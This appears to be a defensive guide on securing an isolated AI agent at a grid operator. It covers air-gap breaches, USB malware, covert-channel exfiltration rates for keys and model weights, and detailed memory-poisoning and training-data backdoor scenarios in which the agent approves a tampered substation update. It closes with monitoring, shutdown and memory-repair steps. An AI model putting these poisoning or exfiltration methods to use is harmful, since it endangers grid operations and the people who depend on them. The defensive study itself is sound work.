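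Isolation made the recovery harder. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* that most of the affected machines had no internet access, so the defenders couldn't download clean software directly from its makers. The servers also ran several versions of Linux, and each version needed matching replacements. Sygnia rehearsed the recovery on a laboratory copy, examined every machine beforehand, prepared ways to reverse a failed change, and tested logins immediately after each replacement.

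Attackers may return even after a careful removal. Sygnia's *China-Nexus Threat Group ‘Velvet Ant’ Abuses F5 Load Balancers for Persistence* describes a 2024 case in which the same group kept coming back through dormant access it had left on old servers and unpatched network equipment that nobody monitored.

### What Highland proves

Muncaster, Clubic and Centrum.cz all call the isolated part of the network air-gapped. By the stricter definition it was only segmented, because a server in the ordinary network could open a login session to a machine inside. With a strict air gap, the fourth step would have failed because there would have been no connection. Highland is therefore not evidence that attackers can cross a strict air gap.

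It does show that an organisation can treat a network as isolated for ten years while attackers use a path into it. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps told Muncaster that defenders should ask whether any path to a system exists, rather than whether the system connects directly to the internet. In July 2025, Sygnia described another group linked to China, Fire Ant, that reached supposedly isolated systems through virtualisation software, which runs several virtual computers on one machine.

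The grid operator could create the same weakness by letting a technician log in to the agent's host from the office. An intruder who took over that connection could edit the memory store without getting the agent to save anything.

Attackers can do some of this without state backing. Xavier Mertens of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Muncaster that criminals who hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency have long used altered versions of OpenSSH. The ten years of careful concealment are harder to copy, but another security executive in the article expects AI to reduce the time and skill needed.

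### Removable media

Malicious code can enter an air-gapped system in files that staff carry in. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Somebody apparently brought it in on a USB stick around 2007, after three years of planning, according to The Register (2020). In 2008, a worm called agent.btz spread from a USB drive into classified US military networks, and the Pentagon temporarily banned such drives.

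Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, point out that Stuxnet's makers revised it several times while it was in use. Revising code lets attackers respond when defenders adapt, but delivering each new version by hand is risky. A more recent set of tools avoids this risk by using the staff's own drives to carry code across the air gap.

The security company Zscaler discovered these tools in December 2025 in a campaign it calls Ruby Jumper, and it attributes them with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. According to *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026), the attack starts on a connected Windows computer when the victim opens a malicious shortcut file. The shortcut displays an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article while it installs the first of several programs in the background.

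One of these programs, VIRUSTASK, spreads the infection. When somebody plugs in a drive with at least 2 gigabytes free, it hides the files on the drive and puts shortcuts with the same names in their place. Clicking one of these shortcuts later on an isolated computer infects that computer.

A second program, THUMBSBD, runs on the connected computer and copies the attackers' commands to a hidden folder on the drive, disguised as the Windows recycle bin. An infected isolated computer searches the folder for commands marked with an identifier calculated from its own disk, runs them, and saves the results in the same folder. When the drive returns to a connected computer, THUMBSBD can send the results to the attackers.

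Suppose the grid operator's engineers carry one drive in and out every week. Attackers with tools like these could send about 50 sets of commands a year and read the results of each before writing the next. This restores much of the trial and error that an air gap is supposed to prevent, and a patient attacker would hardly mind the slow pace.

Park names no isolated victim, so the campaign is evidence that APT37 has built the tools, but not that it has crossed an air gap with them. The tools are also fairly easy to block, because they work only on Windows and someone has to click a shortcut to start the infection. An import machine that accepts only a short list of file types would reject the shortcuts. If staff bring files in on write-once discs and never take those discs out, the attackers can't use them to get results back.

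### The Japanese army's USB drives

In June 2026 the Japanese news group Nikkei reported, citing leaked internal documents, that Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force had used infected USB drives for nearly a year. The drives were counterfeits that reached the army in March 2024 during earthquake relief work, according to *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026).

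CyberInsider reports that more than 50 computers were affected, including some used for classified command and control. Staff at a headquarters in Itami, near Osaka, discovered the malware in February 2025 after they noticed one computer running slowly and examined a recently connected drive. The discovery was largely luck, because better-written malware might not have slowed the computer.

Japan's army has acknowledged that the USB drives went undetected for nearly a year, and the government is preparing to survey USB device use in local governments nationwide (Nakanishi, 2026, *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident*).

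This is stronger evidence than Ruby Jumper because the drives reached working military computers. Those computers were on sensitive networks, but not necessarily all of them were air-gapped. The timing also matters because people accept equipment more readily in an emergency. A grid operator faces similar conditions after a major storm, when repair crews from other companies arrive with laptops and drives, and engineers need software installed within hours.

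### Insiders and suppliers

An authorised person can carry data across an air gap without any malware. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with access to a classified network separate from the internet, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from that network and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010.

At the grid operator, an engineer with similar access could copy the agent's records or add a false one. Requiring two people for every export and change to the agent's memory would force the engineer to recruit or deceive a colleague. It would do less to stop somebody from memorising the names of a few vulnerable substations.

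An attacker who compromises a supplier can reach many of its customers at once. Unit 42's *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems* describes a spying group that targeted a type of secure USB drive made by a South Korean defence company. The drive and its management software had features designed to meet South Korean security guidelines, so an organisation that allowed only approved drives could still have let this one in.

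Unit 42 calls the technique uncommon. A supplier can also deliver hardware with a hidden function. In 2024, pagers and radios that Hezbollah had bought turned out to contain explosives.

The attack on the grid agent is a supply-chain attack too, so a check on where the files came from would find nothing wrong.

### How a covert channel works

Malicious code on an isolated computer may have no removable drive on which to send data out. It can then use a covert channel, which needs something the code can vary and a sensor near enough to detect the change. The attacker decides in advance which state stands for 1, which stands for 0, and how long each lasts.

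Attackers can use almost any part of a computer to send data across an air gap. *SmartAttack* (2025) lists earlier demonstrations that sent radio signals to a nearby phone, flashed a hard drive's light, or used the magnetic field around a processor. In another, one computer heated up and a neighbouring computer's temperature sensor detected the change.

*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) describes a channel that uses the controls for USB power and devices. Malicious code with administrator rights turns a connected mouse on for 1 and off for 0, and somebody who can see the mouse reads the message from its light. In a second version, an app on a phone charging from the computer records when the charging starts and stops. None of the stolen data passes through the USB data connection, so monitoring file transfers wouldn't reveal the theft.

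The mouse carried 1 bit per second on a Windows laptop, and the phones carried 0.2 to 0.25. A keyboard and a headset adapter didn't work at all, and on a Linux desktop only the phones worked. The researchers also picked up radio signals from the USB cable, but only with an antenna touching it.

At a rate of 1 bit per second, the time to send a 256-bit encryption key is:

256 bits / 1 bit per second = 256 seconds ≈ 4.3 minutes

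The table shows the same calculation for the highest rates that Choi and colleagues list for their own and earlier channels. It also covers the 10-kilobyte list of vulnerable substations and the weights of a 240-gigabyte model.

| Channel | Receiver | Highest rate | 256-bit key | Substation list | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor heat (BitWhisper) | Temperature sensor | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 14 months | 27 million years |
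| USB power (SPECTER) | Observer or camera | 1 bit/s | 4.3 minutes | 22 hours | 61,000 years |
| Processor's magnetic field (MAGNETO) | Phone's magnetic sensor | 5 bit/s | 51 seconds | 4.4 hours | 12,000 years |
| Internal speaker (CASPER) | Microphone | 20 bit/s | 13 seconds | 67 minutes | 3,000 years |
| Radio from USB data lines (USBee) | Radio receiver | 640 bit/s | 0.4 seconds | 2 minutes | 95 years |
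| Power consumption (PowerHammer) | Sensor on the power line | 1,000 bit/s | 0.3 seconds | 80 seconds | 61 years |

At SPECTER's rate, sending out the weights would take about 600 years, even if a thief first compressed them 100 times. The fastest channel, at 1,000 bits per second, would send the same compressed copy in about seven months. The thief would have to keep a sensor on the power line undetected for all that time.

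A USB drive can move data out far faster than blinking lights can. If staff carry out one 64-gigabyte drive a week, that averages up to about 850,000 bits per second, and four trips could take the whole model. An operator worried about stolen weights should therefore control its drives first.

Keys and short lists need protection from covert channels. A leaked key may even let an attacker steal the weights. In the SL5 draft, staff use encrypted drives to move models between enclaves. An attacker who had copied one of these drives could decrypt it once malicious code inside an enclave sent out the 256-bit key. This is a strong reason to keep keys in a separate component that the host can't read.

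### What can go wrong for the attacker

Researchers obtained all these rates under conditions they had arranged. Choi and colleagues sent one 48-bit message over the radio version without an error, but they didn't measure the error rate of any version. A single wrong bit makes a key useless, but the code could send the key three times and the attacker could take the majority value for each bit. This would still take only about 13 minutes at 1 bit per second.

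The signals may also be visible. A mouse that keeps switching off will annoy anyone using it, so the attacker would have to wait until nobody was at the computer. Choi and colleagues suggest monitoring for repeated attempts to disable and enable the same device. They haven't tested such a detector, and malicious code with administrator rights might be able to interfere with it.

Besides malicious code inside the air gap, the attacker needs a receiver within range, which usually means a person or compromised device nearby. This gives defenders two chances to catch him. Banning phones and cameras from the room removes two of SPECTER's receivers, and shielding blocks many radio signals.

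### Sending commands in

Covert channels can also carry commands to malicious code that is already inside. Staat and colleagues compare several methods:

| Signal | What receives it | Longest distance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Temperature sensor | 0.4 m | 0.002 bit/s |
| Ultrasound | Microphone | 8 m | 166 bit/s |
| Laser | Indicator light used as a sensor | 25 m | 18,200 bit/s |
| Infrared | Camera | 130 m | 100 bit/s |
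| Radio | Temperature sensor | 20 m | 2.5 bit/s |
| Radio, new method | The device's own circuits | 20 m | 1,000 bit/s |

The new method works on embedded devices, the small computers built into other equipment. The metal tracks on their circuit boards act as weak antennas, and their chips usually contain a circuit that measures voltage. Malicious code can recover a radio signal from that circuit's readings, even though the device has no radio. Unlike the laser and infrared methods, this one doesn't need a clear line of sight. All 14 devices that Staat and colleagues tested, including a drone and several cryptocurrency wallets, could pick up signals.

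The grid operator probably faces more risk at the substations than in the agent's shielded room. If the agent approves a tampered update, the harmful code could wait on a substation controller for a radio command from someone outside the fence. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-kilobyte command would take eight seconds to send. The attacker could time a blackout, or call it off, without a network connection. The researchers didn't test grid equipment, though, and a metal cabinet might block the signal.

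### When the imported text is the attack

Stuxnet and the Ruby Jumper tools are programs, so they can't do anything until they run on the isolated computer. Defenders can make that difficult by removing active content from incoming files, allowing only signed programs to run, and converting documents to plain text. None of these measures would change the supplier's sentence about a licence server.

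An attacker can compromise an AI agent without running a program, because the agent may store a false claim from any document it reads. The attacker needs no software flaw, administrator rights or covert channel.

There appears to be no public report of an attacker crossing an air gap this way. But the same steps worked in laboratory tests on connected agents, and once a document passes the import checks, an isolated agent reads it just as a connected one would.

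Imported training data could do more lasting damage. Suppose the operator trains its model further on several years of software reviews, and an attacker has planted examples that label every update with a certain marker as safe. The model could learn to approve anything that carries the marker. The weights would still match their approved hash, because the operator calculated the hash after the training. Repeating old reviews as a test would probably reveal nothing unless one of them contained the marker.

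The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues treats reliable screening of such content as an open research problem. Until it is solved, an operator can reduce how much free text it imports. Engineers could import a form with fixed fields for the version number, the file hashes and every address the installer contacts, instead of the full release notes. The licence server would appear in the address field, where an engineer could check it against the approved list. The agent would lose the supplier's explanations, some of which it needs to tell a harmless change from a dangerous one. For training, the operator could use only reviews written by its own engineers, although these may also repeat what a supplier told the engineers.

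## What should happen when tampering is suspected inside an isolated system?

An air gap limits how many documents somebody has to check, though it can't keep false statements out of the documents that are imported. Suppose the grid operator's isolated agent receives 40 files a day. At five minutes each, one person can read them all in 3 hours and 20 minutes, but nobody could read the agent's 2,000 daily notes. Checking files instead of notes also produces fewer false alarms. If 5 of the year's 14,600 files are hostile, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless items raises about 146 false alarms a year on the files, compared with 7,300 on the notes.

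Isolation also makes tampering harder to notice and repair. According to joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners, isolated systems get patches late, their scanning tools go out of date, and their operators see less of what is happening outside.

Outsiders see little or nothing of an isolated network, so the operator's own staff have to find the problem. Losing outside warnings is serious. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that 34 per cent of the organisations whose intrusions the company investigated in 2025 first heard of them from an outsider other than the attacker. The model's developer also can't log in to help. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that the US agency wants operators to plan for a crisis in which vendors are unreliable and attackers may already have some access to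 operational networks.

### Monitoring inside the gap

The operator can put a log machine in a separate locked room inside the facility and connect the agent's host to it through a data diode. The host sends a record of every import, memory operation, retrieved note, tool call and verdict. An intruder who later takes over the host can't change records already sent through the diode. Different people should administer the two machines, so no single insider can alter both.

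Mandiant recommends forwarding logs immediately and raising an alarm if they stop arriving, because skilled intruders clear logs to hide their activity. Since the log machine can't query the host to check that it is still working, the host should number its records and send a short signal every few seconds. If a record number is skipped or the signal stops, someone has to investigate.

The diode protects records already sent, but an intruder who controls the host can send false ones from then on. The import station and the machine that checks outgoing verdicts should therefore send their own logs through separate diodes. An approval that appears in one log but not the other would be a reason to investigate.

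Staff also need to monitor the air gap. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends inspecting the tables that direct network traffic and regularly testing whether critical and outside networks can reach each other. In this facility, they should never be able to. If a test shows that they can, somebody has created a connection like the one intruders used for years in Operation Highland.

### An attack that gets past both measures

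An attacker who expects isolation would plant a different sentence from the one about the licence server. Suppose that on 3 March, staff import release notes saying that later versions of a substation controller's software will add a scheduled maintenance task. Reviewers approve the claim, and the agent stores it in its own words. On 12 June, staff import a tampered update with a scheduled task that will open circuit breakers on a chosen date next winter. The agent finds the new task in its tests but mistakes it for the maintenance task described in its note, so it recommends approval. An engineer then authorises the update.

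After March, the attacker never needs to contact the agent. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, assumes the same pattern: the attacker inserts a text once, and the agent's ordinary tasks do the rest. The operator still has six chances to stop the attack:

| Date | What happens | What could catch it | Why that might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A reviewer reads the release notes | A phone call to the supplier about any new installer behaviour | The claim looks routine |
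| 3 March | The agent summarises them | A source label that stays with the summary | The software labels the note as the agent's own |
| March to June | The note sits in memory | A scheduled check of notes that rest on a single outside source | Nothing contradicts it |
| 12 June | The update arrives | A comparison with a copy obtained by another route | The supplier distributes the tampered version everywhere |
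| 12 June | The agent retrieves the note | A rule that outside text can't explain away a test result | The operator allows exceptions to save time |
| 12 June | The engineer authorises the update | The raw test results, shown before the agent's explanation | The engineer reads only the report |

If each of the six checks independently had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the attack, it would get past all of them 1.6 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because the same plausible wording can mislead the reviewer, the agent and the engineer.

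*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed planted statements through similar stages in 310 cases, using 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. On average, the statement stayed in memory in 84 per cent of cases. The agent later recalled it in 76 per cent, relied on it in 54 per cent and completed the harmful action in 50 per cent. The largest drop came when the agent decided whether to rely on what it recalled, so the rule about test results may be the most useful check to strengthen. These agents had no import reviewer or authorising engineer, so the 50 per cent figure doesn't predict the grid operator's risk.

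### Stopping the agent

Suppose an engineer phones the supplier on 3 July about something else and learns that no version of its software adds a scheduled task. Little tested advice exists on what to do next. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, found that only 2 of the 452 safeguards in the literature dealt with recovery.

The engineer on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager, because a delay could let another harmful update through, while stopping it unnecessarily would delay some reviews. An incident leader named in advance then decides what to restore, and the control room manager decides what to do with the substations. Restarting the agent should require two people, one of whom had no part in the June approval.

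Staff should stop the agent from acting but leave its computer running, because switching it off would erase evidence in working memory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic and freezing queued work. At the grid operator, this means withdrawing the key that signs verdicts and halting all writes to memory. The substations must also stop installing anything the agent has approved since 3 March. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts such steps first because they work even when nobody knows where the tampering is. That paper analyses published attacks and doesn't test its advice.

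On a connected system, suddenly stopping an agent can alert an intruder, who may then destroy evidence or attack sooner than planned. Isolation reduces this risk because an outside attacker can't see the agent stop, but an insider could still tell them.

The June update is already on substation controllers, so stopping the agent doesn't remove the danger. Engineers have to disconnect those controllers, run the equipment by hand where necessary, and reinstall the old software. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a staged plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company, which could apply to substations that still have outside connections:

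1. Disable remote workers' access to the operational network.
2. Disable remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Cut every link between operational and other networks.
4. Cut lower-priority links to other operational networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The guidance recommends defining in advance what triggers each stage and keeping a printed copy of the plan.

### What runs while the agent is off

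The grid keeps running on the software already installed, and engineers review urgent updates themselves. Two engineers test each update on a spare controller with its clock set forward, which might expose a task set to run next winter. They also check addresses and scheduled tasks against the operator's approved list. If each review takes a pair half a day, three pairs can complete six reviews a day, so routine updates will have to wait.

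This fallback works only if engineers keep the skill. In *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, CISA tells operators to practise manual operation and to test backups and standby systems routinely. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, the agency wants plans that cover weeks or months in isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a target of three months. Engineers could stay in practice by reviewing a few updates each month without seeing the agent's verdict.

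### Preserving evidence and finding derived entries

Before anyone repairs the memory, staff should record the hash of the weights and copy everything else that could have influenced the agent: the memory store and its search index, summaries, standing instructions, add-ons, settings and logs. They should capture the working memory before shutting down the host, then use a separate machine to copy its disks, because a compromised operating system could return clean versions of altered files. Two people should then sign the hashes of the copies and store them on write-once media.

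Asking an agent to clean its own memory is unreliable. Chen and colleagues asked poisoned agents to repair their memory without telling them what was wrong. On average, the agents removed the planted content in 86 per cent of cases, kept every memory they needed in 63 per cent, and did both in 56 per cent. Among agents using the A-MEM memory system, the rate of doing both ranged from 21 to 93 per cent, depending on the agent and model. A language model graded the repairs, and its grades matched those of human graders on about nine in ten sampled judgements.

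Deleting the original note isn't enough either, because the agent may have used it to write others. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. The system reads earlier memories when it writes new ones, so a false claim can spread well beyond the first note. Deleted text can also survive in unused parts of the database, index files and backups. The surviving text helps investigators, but a careless restoration could bring the false claim back.

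The operator therefore needs to follow the provenance links from the suspect document:

affected entries = the document + everything derived from it, directly or through other entries

Suppose the release notes led to note A, and the agent combined A with a genuine test log to write summary B. It then used B to write review rule C. All three are affected, even though B also contains true information from the log.

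*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws all the affected entries, then rebuilds those that still have valid support. Summary B could return without the claim from A, and the system would rewrite rule C only after B had passed its checks. In six existing memory systems, 70 to 94 per cent of affected entries remained available after a source changed. With the new method none did, but that follows from its design and holds only if the provenance records are complete.

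After a source was deleted, the method restored only 22 per cent of the potentially repairable entries in one benchmark and 5 per cent in the other. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that summaries which discard detail can destroy the links this kind of repair depends on. If links are missing, investigators can search for similar wording, or use MemAudit's approach and replay the June decision without particular notes.

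Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven ways to recover a memory store that contained 30 planted entries. The score rewards removing false entries and keeping useful ones:

score = harmonic mean(share of poison removed, share of useful entries kept) × resistance to reappearance

Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory store both scored zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method short of wiping the store removed falsehoods embedded in otherwise true entries from trusted sources, so a person has to review those. Munirathinam also created the benchmark, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test.

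### How far back to restore

If the release notes are the only problem, the operator can withdraw the entries derived from them and keep the rest. At 40 imports and 2,000 notes a day, the average is 50 notes per import, so losing even several hundred entries would be minor. But if investigators can't identify the source, or find that somebody edited the store directly, they need a snapshot from before the tampering began.

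*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that espionage intruders stayed a median of 122 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median was also 122 days for cases involving North Korean IT workers, but 14 days for all intrusions. By coincidence, 3 July is 122 days after the agent stored the false claim. If the operator keeps snapshots for 30 days, the oldest one available that day is from 3 June and already contains the claim.

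The table shows what the operator would discard by going back further, assuming that the agent still writes 2,000 notes a day:

| Time to go back | Why choose it | Notes discarded | Imports to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Median for all Mandiant cases | 28,000 | 560 |
| 122 days | Median for espionage | 244,000 | 4,880 |
| 393 days | Average for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor | 786,000 | 15,720 |
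| 10 years | Operation Highland | 7.3 million | 146,000 |

A 122-day limit would still be too short for about half of the espionage cases, because 122 days is the median. Mandiant's numbers also leave out undiscovered intrusions. The numbers measure how long intruders stayed in ordinary networks, and no comparable figure seems to exist for false notes in an agent's memory.

Saving storage is a weak reason to delete old snapshots. A year of notes takes up 365 megabytes, or about 4.9 gigabytes if each note is stored with a vector of 1,536 four-byte numbers. After ten years, a full snapshot would take up about 49 gigabytes. The operator could keep 30 daily, 52 weekly and 120 monthly snapshots of that size in under 10 terabytes. At least one set should be offline, where neither the agent nor its administrators can delete it.

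Operators have to keep logs for as long as they keep snapshots. Kutscher warns that the usual 90-day retention period is too short for long intrusions. On 3 July, a 90-day log would begin on 4 April, so the record of the March import would be gone. Microsoft recommends keeping enough history to investigate and roll back, but notes that operators have to weigh retention against cost and privacy. A grid operator has good reason to keep its technical notes for years because they contain little personal data.

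### Replaying inputs and rebuilding the host

Staff should first load the snapshot of 2 March on a separate machine, in what Mandiant calls an isolated recovery environment. The agent then reprocesses the imports since that date in their original order, without the suspect release notes. At two minutes each, 4,880 imports would take almost seven days. Rechecking them all by hand at five minutes each would take one person 407 hours, or about ten working weeks, so staff should start with files from the affected supplier.

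The replay won't reproduce the old memory exactly, because the model may word or select its notes differently. The model could also store another false claim that nobody has noticed. Signed confirmations from engineers should take priority, and other outside claims should stay in quarantine until somebody confirms them. The operator can then repeat the old reviews with the new memory, and should investigate any approval that becomes a hold, although a difference in wording might be the cause.

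A false document can enter the agent's memory without the host being compromised, in which case the log would show an ordinary import followed by an ordinary write. But a note in memory with no matching write in the log, a gap in the records or an altered program would be reason to rebuild the machine from its firmware upwards, or replace it. The operator should do this before loading the recovered memory or creating new keys, since an intruder could steal any keys created on the old machine.

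Staff can't download clean software in an emergency, as in Operation Highland, so the operator needs verified installation files and spare hardware on site. An investigator in that case, quoted by Muncaster, recommends regularly copying critical networks offline and often testing whether the copies work.

Before the agent returns to service, staff should give it the June update again, along with other known attacks and some harmless updates. It can then review new updates alongside the engineers for several weeks, with no power to approve anything. If its verdicts match the engineers', or the engineers can explain the differences, the two people responsible for the restart can restore the agent's signing key.
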